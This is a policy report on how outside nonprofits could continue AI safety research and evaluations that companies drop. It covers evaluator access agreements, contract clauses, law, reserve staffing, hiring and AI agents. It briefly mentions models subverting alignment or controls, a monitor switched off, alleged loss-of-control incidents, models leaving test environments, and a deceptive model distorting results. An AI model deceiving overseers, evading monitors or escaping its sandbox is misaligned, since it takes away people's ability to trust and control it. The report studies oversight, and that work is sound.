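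Climate Central has kept the database going so far. It published a full-year report for 2025, and Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaiʻi already had a billion-dollar disaster this year. Will there be another?* (2026) reported that the database was still running in September 2026, with plans to add disasters that caused at least $100 million in damage. But Climate Central still depends on others to collect the data, including federal agencies that have faced cuts.

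### When a company owns the material

*Private sector revives the climate disaster database Trump tried to squash* (Freedman, 2026) reports that Smith brought the database and its methodology with him. A researcher leaving an AI company usually couldn't do that, because the company typically owns the code, the experiment logs and even the notes on what failed. Confidentiality duties may also limit what the researcher can explain to a successor. NOAA left its archive available to everyone, whereas a company can close a project and keep all of it private. A new team can also count storm damage again from other records, but it can't repeat an experiment without access to the model.

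Companies could make up for some of this by publishing a little at a time while a project is still healthy:

- a two-page note each quarter with the question, the failed attempts and the next experiments in order;
- code that reproduces one central result on an open-weight model, with a licence that lets others reuse it;
- the rough amount of computing power that each main experiment took.

The code is the most important item because outsiders can run the reproduction test on it without the company's help. It also takes the most work to prepare, particularly if the team has used only the company's own models and tools.

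The notes would take much less time. If each researcher spent two days a quarter on them, they would use eight days a year, or a little under 4% of their working time. The 15 people with movable work in the hypothetical 60-person programme would spend a total of 120 days a year, or 24 staff-weeks. The company would recover some of that time, since new employees need the same information as outsiders.

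Companies have legitimate reasons to hold some of this back. A list of next experiments can reveal product plans, and publishing the questions from a biological-weapons test could help people trying to build such weapons. For dangerous topics, a company could publish its scoring method but not the questions. It could delay publishing commercial secrets by six months, but if it closed the team, outsiders would be missing the last six months of work. The delay should be as short as the company can tolerate, and it shouldn't apply to failed attempts that reveal nothing about a product.

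## Securing access and legal permission in advance

An outside team with a complete file, enough money and the right people could still be unable to continue a dropped project if the company denies it access to the model. In the hypothetical programme with 60 staff, hiring twice as many people would not help with the 20 jobs that depended on access.

### Access after a pullback

Money can't replace access, partly because some of what outsiders need to see isn't in the model. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. One example is whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, which nobody can check by testing a released model, however much computing power they have. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator (one whose staff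 work inside the company) when it published this, but its argument holds regardless.

About two years ago, a METR staff member wrote that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's own capacity or expertise. That was fair at the time. When METR's staff tested GPT-4 before its release, they had neither the final model nor a way to train it further.

Companies became more willing to give independent organizations access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chain-of-thought. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided which of that information METR could disclose. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much broader access.

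Staff numbers therefore matter more now. Six people are between 12% and 29% of the staff METR had in January, and the six Apollo is sending to OpenAI are 30–40% of its staff. Both groups may have grown since, but neither could easily spare six people for every large developer. METR's old claim is now only partly true. At Anthropic, METR's own capacity may be the tighter limit, while at OpenAI evaluators still complain about access.

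Anyone planning to take over a company's safety work has to consider how much access outsiders will keep after the company cuts back. The same executives control the safety budget and outsiders' access, and a company that has just closed a safety team may not want them examining its work. Their contact at the company also tends to be a safety researcher. If that person's team closes, the access agreement may still be in force, but nobody at the company will be responsible for answering questions or fixing a broken login.

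In the invented programme, a quarter of the work needs no access and another third does, so the expected absorbed share is 25% + q × 33%, where q is the probability that the organization still has access after the pullback. Suppose the organization has an 80% chance of access in an ordinary year but only a 30% chance after a pullback. Using the lower figure reduces the expected share from 52% to 35%, a difference of 10 jobs out of 60. These probabilities are invented, but a planner who uses the ordinary-year figure will probably hire too many people for the work that needs access.

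### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants outsiders to examine the material and publish their conclusions instead. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access that the company is developing:

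- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can dispute them publicly.
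- Evaluators in the third tier get access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as in the second. METR is in this tier.

The first tier is a poor basis for a takeover because, under the approval rule, an organization could finish its work and then be unable to show it to anyone. The first tier may still be a sensible place to start, since Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

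In OpenAI's first phase, announced on 16 November, each of the four organizations has its own assignment, and there are no tiers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation of whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. Apollo will look for signs of this in training, evaluations and internal use, and check whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, lists code, datasets, reinforcement learning records and intermediate versions of models among the materials OpenAI will provide.

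| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Anthropic's September pledge | Four months |
| Scope | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Agreed claims about specific models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
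| Publication | No veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices | Independent conclusions in two public reports |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR can dispute it publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can explain the effect |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact material just because it is unfavourable. But according to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

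This rule would cause more trouble in a takeover than in an assessment. Researchers tend to describe failed attempts and pass on tacit skills in conversation, and the logs may not contain either.

The other three organizations have different jobs. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could still help prepare Goodfire to take over safety work, because its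 staff will practise doing the work as well as judging it.

Payment can also make outsiders dependent on the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together, that would be about $400 million a year, more than three times what philanthropists gave the whole AI safety field in 2024. An evaluator that relies on this money could lose both its income and its access if Anthropic pulled back. Anthropic's criteria also exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company, which leaves open how to treat donors who hold it.

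It is safest to assume that either company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, unless a contract says otherwise. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially to act as a regulator would. METR acknowledges the social ties. They are a weakness in an auditor, though they might help an organization that needs to recruit Anthropic's former staff quickly.

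Some evidence suggests that criticism alone doesn't end access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, for example, that a staff survey on model use had too small a sample and provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is only one case, and Anthropic was promoting outside scrutiny at the time.

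### Altman's pledge and the evaluators' own conditions

The November terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators on 12 September. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

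The complaints grew after the announcement. Apollo at first called the pilot an ambitious first step. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Transluce said its access also fell short of an employee's.

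OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluations yet. That is true, and Anthropic says the same, but Anthropic still offered METR much broader access a month earlier. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord on AI that OpenAI signed in September, and he is probably right.

The best available draft of a standard is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its five conditions are:

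- Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No AI company owns them or does other significant business with them, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
- Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and they can say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings, methods and terms of access. Redactions are time-limited and protect only a few critical interests, such as security and privacy.
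- The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, including through lawsuits, and their funding is secure even if they publish such results.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Although several signatories run or work for evaluation organizations and so would benefit from these conditions, the list is still useful for judging existing arrangements. METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to meeting the conditions, but Anthropic withholds model architecture, which the forum's exception for third-party data doesn't cover. Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall far short of the access condition. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so whether it meets the first condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

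None of the five conditions covers what happens when a company withdraws. An evaluator could have all of them in its contract and still lose its access without warning. The forum says its list isn't comprehensive, and an organization preparing for a company to withdraw would need to add its own terms on notice and records.

### The October firings

On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company didn't say what the information was.

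Korbak, METR's contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not explain further. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

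Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the policy and the messages.

An outside organization's agreement with a company should list the kinds of material that employees can share and name a person who approves anything else. The organization shouldn't rely on a friendly contact to judge what is safe to share, because the contact may lose their job over a mistake. Both sides should keep a record of what was shared and who approved it. If a document arrives without approval, the recipient should stop reading and give it to a lawyer, however useful it looks. These rules will make collaboration slower and more awkward, but an informal exchange would probably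 stop altogether once an employee was fired over it.

The three researchers also feared that the episode had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly. If they are right, outsiders will learn less from conversations, even where the rules allow them. The quarterly project notes would then be more valuable, because the company has already cleared them and a successor can read them without putting anyone at risk.

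### Clauses to negotiate beforehand

An outside organization has the most bargaining power while a company still wants to name it in an announcement. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open late in the talks. The day before the agreement, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff and timely publication. Nobody outside the talks knows how much this helped, but METR would have had much less bargaining power if the companies had already cut back their safety work.

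The periods in this table are untested starting points, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording.

| Clause | What to ask for | Current backing |
|---|---|---|
| Survival after a reorganization | The agreement binds the company, whichever team hosts the outsiders. A new contact takes over within ten working days. | Contract only |
| Notice before withdrawal | 90 days, except after a suspected security breach | Contract only |
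| Retained records | The company keeps saved models, logs and test results for two years after closing a project. | Contract, plus any legal duty to preserve evidence |
| Safe harbour for research | No lawsuits or account bans for good-faith research within agreed rules | EU code for some evaluators, otherwise goodwill |
| Staff who change employer | A written list of what a departing researcher can discuss and use | Law often protects the move, but sharing needs the company's permission |

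The 90 days are based on the earlier steps. An organization needs up to three weeks to identify what the company has dropped and two more to test whether strangers can reproduce a result. That leaves about eight weeks to copy records, question the team and finish urgent tests. A company will reasonably want to cut off access immediately if it suspects a leak, but the clause should require it to restore access or start the 90 days once it has investigated.

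Keeping the records would be cheap. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes. Twenty saved versions would take up 80 terabytes, which would cost under $40,000 to store for two years at $20 per terabyte a month. Security is a better reason than cost for a company to object, since a stolen copy could do great harm. The company could keep the models on its own systems and deposit only the logs and code with a neutral third party, which would release them if the company closed the project. Software customers already use this kind of arrangement, called escrow, in case a supplier goes out of business.

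The agreement should also explicitly allow outsiders to continue the work. Current agreements for embedded evaluators mostly cover assessment, and permission to inspect a training record doesn't necessarily include permission to build on it. Embedded staff may even be barred from telling colleagues at their own organization what they saw, so they could know exactly how to resume a project and be unable to help.

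Researchers need a safe harbour that covers account bans as well as lawsuits, even for work that needs no special access. To test a released model, they often have to provoke behaviour that the company's terms of use forbid, so the company could suspend their accounts halfway through a study.

### What the law secures

The strongest legal power to demand access belongs to a regulator, the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. An outside organization could try to become one of those experts, but the Commission would decide what to examine, so this would help much more with testing than with continuing a research programme.

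The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators access to their most advanced models, and not to take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, though signing it helps a company show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Appropriate access can range from sending queries to examining the model's internals, so evaluators should still get the details in writing.

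American law offers outsiders less. The companies that signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press described as voluntary, pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but that doesn't entitle any particular organization to keep that role. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it wouldn't protect someone who gave research files to a nonprofit.

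Researchers can move to an outside organization more easily than documents can. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco could start at an outside organization the day after quitting. British courts do enforce reasonable restrictions, which could affect Google DeepMind's staff in London. In both places, researchers can use their general skills in a new job but must keep their former employer's information confidential.

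Lawsuits can help preserve records. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company in litigation usually has to preserve relevant evidence, so OpenAI may have to keep some safety records even if it closes the teams that made them. The lawsuit doesn't give outside researchers a right to read those records, and it may make the company's lawyers more cautious about sharing anything.

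Only a contract can guarantee an outside organization advance notice or access that survives a reorganization, and companies sign these contracts voluntarily. A small nonprofit would also struggle to enforce one against a company with billions in revenue, because a court case could take years and the loss is hard to price. The nonprofit should at least ask for the right to announce that its access has ended, what it was working on and which questions remain open. Apollo can already explain publicly how OpenAI's limits affect its work, so this right would be a modest extension. Such an announcement would also give other organizations and funders a dated, first-hand report of a pullback, which they rarely get.

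## Choosing an organization and keeping qualified people available

An access agreement only helps if qualified people are free to use it. In the invented programme, 15 people's work can move outside straight away, so an outside organization would need about 15 qualified people within weeks, and somebody able to manage them. It could pay a standby team to wait, keep a list of reservists who have other jobs but have agreed to be called up, or do other research while keeping some staff time free. If nobody prepares, someone has to found a new organization when the work is dropped.

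### Four forms compared

The table assumes each person costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. The readiness times are rough estimates, and all include the two weeks needed to reproduce a result from the old team's file.

| Form | Readiness time | Carrying cost per year | Quality of staff | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby team | 2–3 weeks | $4.5 million | Good at first, then declining | The best people leave for real work |
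| List of reservists | 3–6 weeks | $0.8 million | Potentially excellent, but not used to working together | Employers won't release them |
| Working organization with slack | 3–5 weeks | $1.5 million | High, with up-to-date skills | Ordinary projects use up the slack |
| New organization | 4–9 months | Almost nothing | Depends on the founders | The old team has scattered before it opens |

The figure for reservists covers 40 people spending two weeks a year on an exercise, plus a full-time coordinator. The working organization has 75 staff and keeps a fifth of their time free. Keeping that time free costs $4.5 million, the same as the standby team, but the staff do useful work in quiet months, such as improving tools. If that work is worth two-thirds of what they would otherwise have produced, the net cost is $1.5 million.

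The working organization is probably the best choice for most funders, because its staff keep their skills current and already know how to work together. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, claims in its *Research Scientist* job advertisement that it found major issues with Anthropic's latest model on the day of its release. Employers have reason to exaggerate in advertisements, and testing a released model is much easier than taking over a research programme, but reservists on a list could hardly have started work that quickly.

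Even METR and Apollo Research are probably too small to spare 15 people. Five organizations with three free people each could supply them, but someone would have to get all five to release their people at about the same time. Spare capacity also tends to disappear, because a manager with a deadline will give work to anyone who looks free. A funder can protect this capacity by paying for named posts and asking each quarter what the people in them did.

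### ALERT and Sentinel

The best-documented attempt to build a reserve in this field is ALERT, the Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team. Its founders were longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's distant future and therefore to catastrophes that could cut it short. They set out the plan in *Case for emergency response teams* (2022), which Gavin Leech co-wrote.

The plan drew on their experience with Epidemic Forecasting, a research and policy effort they launched during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its main bottleneck was often a shortage of project managers, especially ones who could also do research. They thought it was effective only because the core members already knew each other, and that it would have done much better if those members had trained together beforehand.

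ALERT's founders considered funding a full-time team to wait for emergencies, but doubted that it would work. The people they most wanted had valuable work to do elsewhere, and keeping them "benched" might mean giving up too much of it. This argument is even stronger for AI safety research, where an engineer who spends a year waiting will also fall behind on the newest models.

They proposed a reserve instead:

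- 30 to 50 reservists, each more than 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice;
- teams of perhaps 5 to 10 people, each centred on one field;
- a dormant institution that is already incorporated, has money in its account, and can hire people and make payments;
- managers on call, and someone who watches for emergencies and activates a team when a risk passes a set threshold;
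- a yearly exercise of 7 to 14 days on a practice problem or a minor real one.

The founders expected to recruit mainly academics, consultants and self-employed people. They also liked PhD students, who can often change projects at short notice if their advisers agree.

By October 2022 the project had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and it was well into hiring a director after 30 interviews and trials, but it faded within about a year. In late 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere proposed restarting it in *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, a page on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. He wrote that several people had partly taken up the idea but each had given up "because of the vicissitudes of life".

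The page gives only clues about why the effort lapsed. Sempere thought that gathering reservists was easy and that execution was the hard part. Earlier attempts to get a large budget had failed, which he blamed on large funders being slow to trust people. Joel Becker, who offered the restart $5,000, had heard that Open Philanthropy hesitated because it wanted a leader who met a very high standard, though he warned that he might be misremembering. The effort most likely lapsed because nobody with enough backing stayed in charge, in which case a longer list of reservists wouldn't have saved it.

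Sempere went ahead on a small budget, and the project became Sentinel. Its foresight team looks for signs of a coming catastrophe, and its reserve team, which had about 10 people in August 2024, is meant to respond. ALERT had planned to get employed specialists released from their jobs, whereas Sempere described his reservists as capable but "mostly unattached". Relying on unattached people avoids having to get them released, but it would exclude most of the people who can take over an interpretability project, because they already have jobs.

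Sentinel's reserve is also much cheaper than the one in the table. In late 2024 it was seeking about $50,000 a year, before overheads, for a response team that would recruit 20 reservists. That is $2,500 a year per reservist, less than a quarter of the cost of two weeks' work by an engineer paid $300,000 a year. It might pay for a coordinator's time and some training, but not for specialists to practise on a real research project.

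Sentinel had a trial run during Iran's attacks on Israel. Sempere reported afterwards that the foresight team was doing very well and the response team less well. He was much more confident that Sentinel could detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than that it could do anything about it.

A company's pullback from safety work is easier to respond to than a war or other catastrophe. A small group of volunteers has little influence over a war and can't know in advance which skills the next catastrophe will require. The people organizing a reserve for dropped safety work know roughly which skills it needs, and a good project file even lists the next experiments. Sentinel's experience is therefore only weak evidence that such a reserve would fail, though it is a good reason to plan the response in as much detail as the detection.

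### Standby contracts and a reserve corps

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the US government could bring in outside AI experts within days or weeks of a national security emergency. According to the paper, the government currently can't do this because even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often about a year or more.

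Many of the proposals come down to doing the paperwork before the emergency. A nonprofit has less paperwork, but it can copy several of them:

| Device | Government proposal | Nonprofit version |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero-hour" contract | Experts stay on retainer with their clearances done, and bill only for hours worked | Agree pay and confidentiality terms and check for conflicts of interest now |
| Framework contract | Agencies settle terms with several suppliers, then place orders in a crisis | Settle terms and day rates with three or four research groups |
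| Redirection clause | Agencies can move contractors they already pay onto the crisis | A funder lets grantees switch staff to a takeover without a new application |
| Joint exercises | Reservists and agencies rehearse together, perhaps twice a year | Reservists run the ten-day reproduction test on a real project file |
| Salary top-up | Employers make up the gap between government pay and normal pay | Universities and other neutral employers do the same |

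The redirection clause may be the best value, because it costs nothing until someone uses it and the people it covers already work together. Framework contracts have a similar advantage. The exercises cost the most, but former officials told O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are particularly prone to coordination failures when their members haven't trained together. The authors suggest holding exercises alongside major AI conferences, where many reservists will be anyway.

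The most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of vetted experts with security clearances who keep their normal jobs until the government calls them up. They would get employment protections like those of military reservists. A nonprofit can't offer legal protection, so it couldn't rely on its reservists unless each employer signed a letter promising to release them and hold their jobs open.

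Reservists would generally serve no more than 130 days a year, which would put them in a legal category with looser conflict-of-interest rules. This would be long enough for urgent tests but too short for most research programmes. A nonprofit's reservists would probably have a similar limit, since few employers will spare someone for longer. Reservists are best used to preserve a project for the first few months while the organization hires permanent staff.

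A reserve could also supply far fewer people than it has on its list. ALERT's standard of 90% would produce 36 people from a list of 40. But suppose that 20 of the 40 work for AI companies, which refuse to release anyone, and that only half of the others are free that month. Then 10 people turn up, five fewer than the invented programme needs. Institute for Law & AI staff and their co-authors warn that employers may resist lending people in an emergency because they need the same expertise themselves. The company that dropped the work also won't want a competitor's employee reading its training records. The list should therefore consist mostly of academics, independent researchers and staff of other nonprofits.

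All of this is still a proposal, based partly on interviews with practitioners. It is better evidence about what slows hiring than about how well a reserve would work.

### Resolution and the speed of founding

Resolution, a nonprofit that launched as Sequent, is the best current test of founding a large organization quickly. It is led by Geoffrey Irving, previously the chief scientist of UK AISI. Resolution combines mathematical theory with experiments to look for principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in testing will also behave well elsewhere. At launch, it aimed to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

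Resolution has moved faster than that. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), it was founded in June and its first big grant was announced in the second week of July. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is providing the money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs.

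Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, a post on a widely read blog, reported that Resolution had found an office and was approaching 30 staff in its first couple of months. *Operations Staff*, a job listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, describes it as growing to more than 60 people in six months. That target is less certain because the board uses AI to write at least some of its summaries.

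Resolution assembled 30 people in a couple of months, enough to cover the movable part of the invented programme twice over, but much of this early growth came from people who were already doing alignment research outside the companies. Its founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and Timaeus then merged into Resolution. The field as a whole therefore gained fewer than 30 researchers, and UK AISI, which other organizations might have counted on in an emergency, lost some of its own.

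If a company closes a team of 15 and most of its members want to stay together, they could probably restart almost as quickly as Resolution did, provided someone pays them. A founder who has to recruit people one at a time would probably need much longer. Few founders have Irving's reputation, or a funder willing to give them its largest AI safety grant ever.

Resolution's hiring speed is also weak evidence about readiness time, which runs until the first useful result. Its founders chose research they already knew, whereas a takeover team has to learn somebody else's project and may also need the company's permission.

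Resolution might be more useful as a host for a team that a company has dropped than as a model for founding a new organization. It plans to give each research director substantial autonomy over direction, hiring and team culture, and it invites people to propose research areas it has missed. The team could become one of its divisions and use the existing office, payroll and security. This would suit theory and small or medium-sized experiments better than dangerous-capability testing, because Resolution is looking for long-term confidence in alignment and doesn't want to be drawn into urgent short-term work.

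### Hiring people from the companies

Hiring the people who did the work is usually the best way to continue it, as Climate Central's experience with Adam Smith suggests. Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists what Resolution offers:

| Engineer level | In person | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| L3 | $236,000 | $141,000 |
| L4 | $346,000 | $208,000 |
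| L5 (senior) | $451,000 | $270,000 |
| L6 (staff) | $670,000 | $402,000 |
| L7 (senior staff) | $930,000 | $738,000 |

These salaries are unusually high for a nonprofit. AI Safety Careers' *Research Scientist* advertises an interpretability job at another organization, Principles of Intelligence, for $100,000 to $250,000. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but can't match frontier companies' equity.

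At Resolution's rates, 15 senior engineers in Berkeley would cost $6.8 million a year before overheads. The $300,000 per person assumed earlier is therefore too low for an organization that wants to compete for them. Remote staff at the same level would cost $4.1 million, but Resolution considers remote work only in exceptional cases. A takeover organization could allow it more often, particularly if the people it wants already live elsewhere.

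Equity can matter more than salary. Companies usually grant shares that vest over several years, and employees who leave lose the part that hasn't vested. If an engineer has $1.2 million in shares that will vest evenly over the next three years, leaving would cost her $400,000 a year, even if the nonprofit matched her salary. The nonprofit could offer a signing payment or ask whether she can take unpaid leave without losing her place in the vesting schedule.

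A plan that depends on hiring the old team is much safer if the company lays the team off than if it reassigns them. Researchers who are laid off usually lose their unvested shares anyway, while those who move to a product team keep them as long as they stay. So far, layoffs don't seem to be the usual pattern. OpenAI kept the Mission Alignment staff, and apparently the Preparedness staff too, so an outside organization would have had to persuade them to give up their equity.

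Holding vested shares in a company can disqualify a former employee from evaluating it, as it would under Anthropic's criteria. That person could still work on theory or open-weight models, so the organization should ask about shareholdings before assigning people to projects.

Some agreements also make leaving riskier. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and threatened in its documents to take vested equity from those who refused. It dropped the practice after Vox exposed it in May 2024, and said it had never taken anyone's equity. Employees still have confidentiality duties after they leave. A nonprofit should pay for an independent lawyer to read a recruit's agreements before the recruit resigns, which costs little compared with a lawsuit.

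Visas can impose the tightest deadline. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. An organization that spends three weeks confirming what a company dropped has used about a third of that time, so it should have an immigration lawyer ready and be able to make an offer within days. Resolution sponsors visas, and FAR.AI does so for staff who work in person. FAR.AI also employs people outside the United States and Singapore through a third-party employer or as contractors, according to another *Research Scientist* listing. A takeover organization could do the same to keep someone who has to leave the country.

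The shortage of managers is the hardest to fix with money. ALERT's founders noticed it during the pandemic, and it persists even though the field now has much more money. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to find and fund founders for new AI safety organizations. Resolution's founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams limits how much funding the field can use, and they admit that their own recruiting may worsen that shortage. Resolution was still looking for a chief operating officer after raising $160 million.

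Other growing organizations are hiring from the same pool of people. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. These organizations will be better able to take over dropped work once they have grown, but until then their best managers will be busy interviewing and training new staff, so they may have no capacity to spare.

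A group that can prepare only one thing should probably recruit managers before engineers. Two people who can each run a team of seven or eight would be enough for the invented programme. They should have led research before, have their employers' written permission to leave at short notice, and run the yearly exercise themselves. If they drop out, the organization should treat its reserve as inactive until it has replaced them, even if many engineers remain on the list.

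### AI systems as extra staff

AI systems could reduce the number of people needed for a takeover by doing some of the work. Resolution's founders think that rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 has made it feasible to automate experiments. They also point to recent progress in mathematics, including an AI result that settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. An agent could plausibly install the old team's code, rerun its main experiment and work through a ranked list of next experiments with clear stopping rules. Good documentation would therefore be even more useful to a team that uses agents.

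Resolution's founders are relying heavily on automation, and even they aren't confident it will work in time. Resolution argues that research takes judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. People learn this through long experience and mentoring, and the founders say that current models don't have it to the same degree as the best human researchers. Models also make mistakes, and mistakes of research judgement can be very hard to catch. The founders therefore expect to start with something like ordinary AI-assisted programming, in which people and models take turns, and to have models from different developers check each other's work. They also plan to test theories against experiments, so that one check can catch errors the other misses.

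In a takeover, people would still have to do several things:

- decide which parts of the dropped work are worth continuing, and when to abandon one;
- interview the old team and learn the tacit skills that the file doesn't contain;
- check whether a surprising result is real, especially if an agent designed the experiment;
- negotiate with the company and take responsibility for what the organization publishes.

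Hazardous work needs more human involvement, because an agent that can run hacking tests can also do damage if it leaves its test environment. The July attack on Hugging Face began with models in this kind of test.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much agents might help. Suppose that 60% of the work in the 15 movable jobs is running and debugging experiments, and that agents cut the human time for this part by three-quarters, after allowing for the time people spend checking. The human work left is 40% plus a quarter of 60%, or 55%, so the programme needs about eight people instead of 15. It would still need six if the agents did all of that part without supervision. Whatever the real figures are, agents can't save time on the other work by getting better at running experiments.

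The six to eight people left would also be the hardest to find, since they would choose the experiments and judge the results. Agents would mostly replace junior engineers, who are easier to hire. Agents would therefore reduce the salary bill more than they would ease the shortage of managers and experienced researchers.

Relying on agents also creates a new dependence on the companies. If the dropped project studied deception in one company's models, it would be unwise to have those models run the experiments without independent checks, because a deceptive model might distort the results. The company could also restrict access to its strongest models, and Resolution expects some of them to be unavailable to the public for long periods. A takeover team should rehearse with agents from at least two developers, plus an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. It also has to pay for the agents'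 computing power.

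## Keeping evaluation tools ready to run

People who can start work immediately also need tests that are ready to run. A good set of test tasks can take months to build, and a company may release its next model before then. An outside organization that hopes to continue a company's capability testing therefore has to build the tools beforehand. It also has to maintain them, because some go out of date within months.

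### Which parts last

In a typical evaluation, software gives a model a task on a closed-off computer and records everything the model does. A scoring rule determines whether the model succeeded. Reviewers read some of the records to check that the score is fair, and compare the result with the time skilled people took on the same task. Someone then writes the report. The lifetimes in this table are rough guesses.

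| Part | Time before it needs work | What makes it go stale |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 3–12 months | Models solve nearly everything, or developers train on similar tasks |
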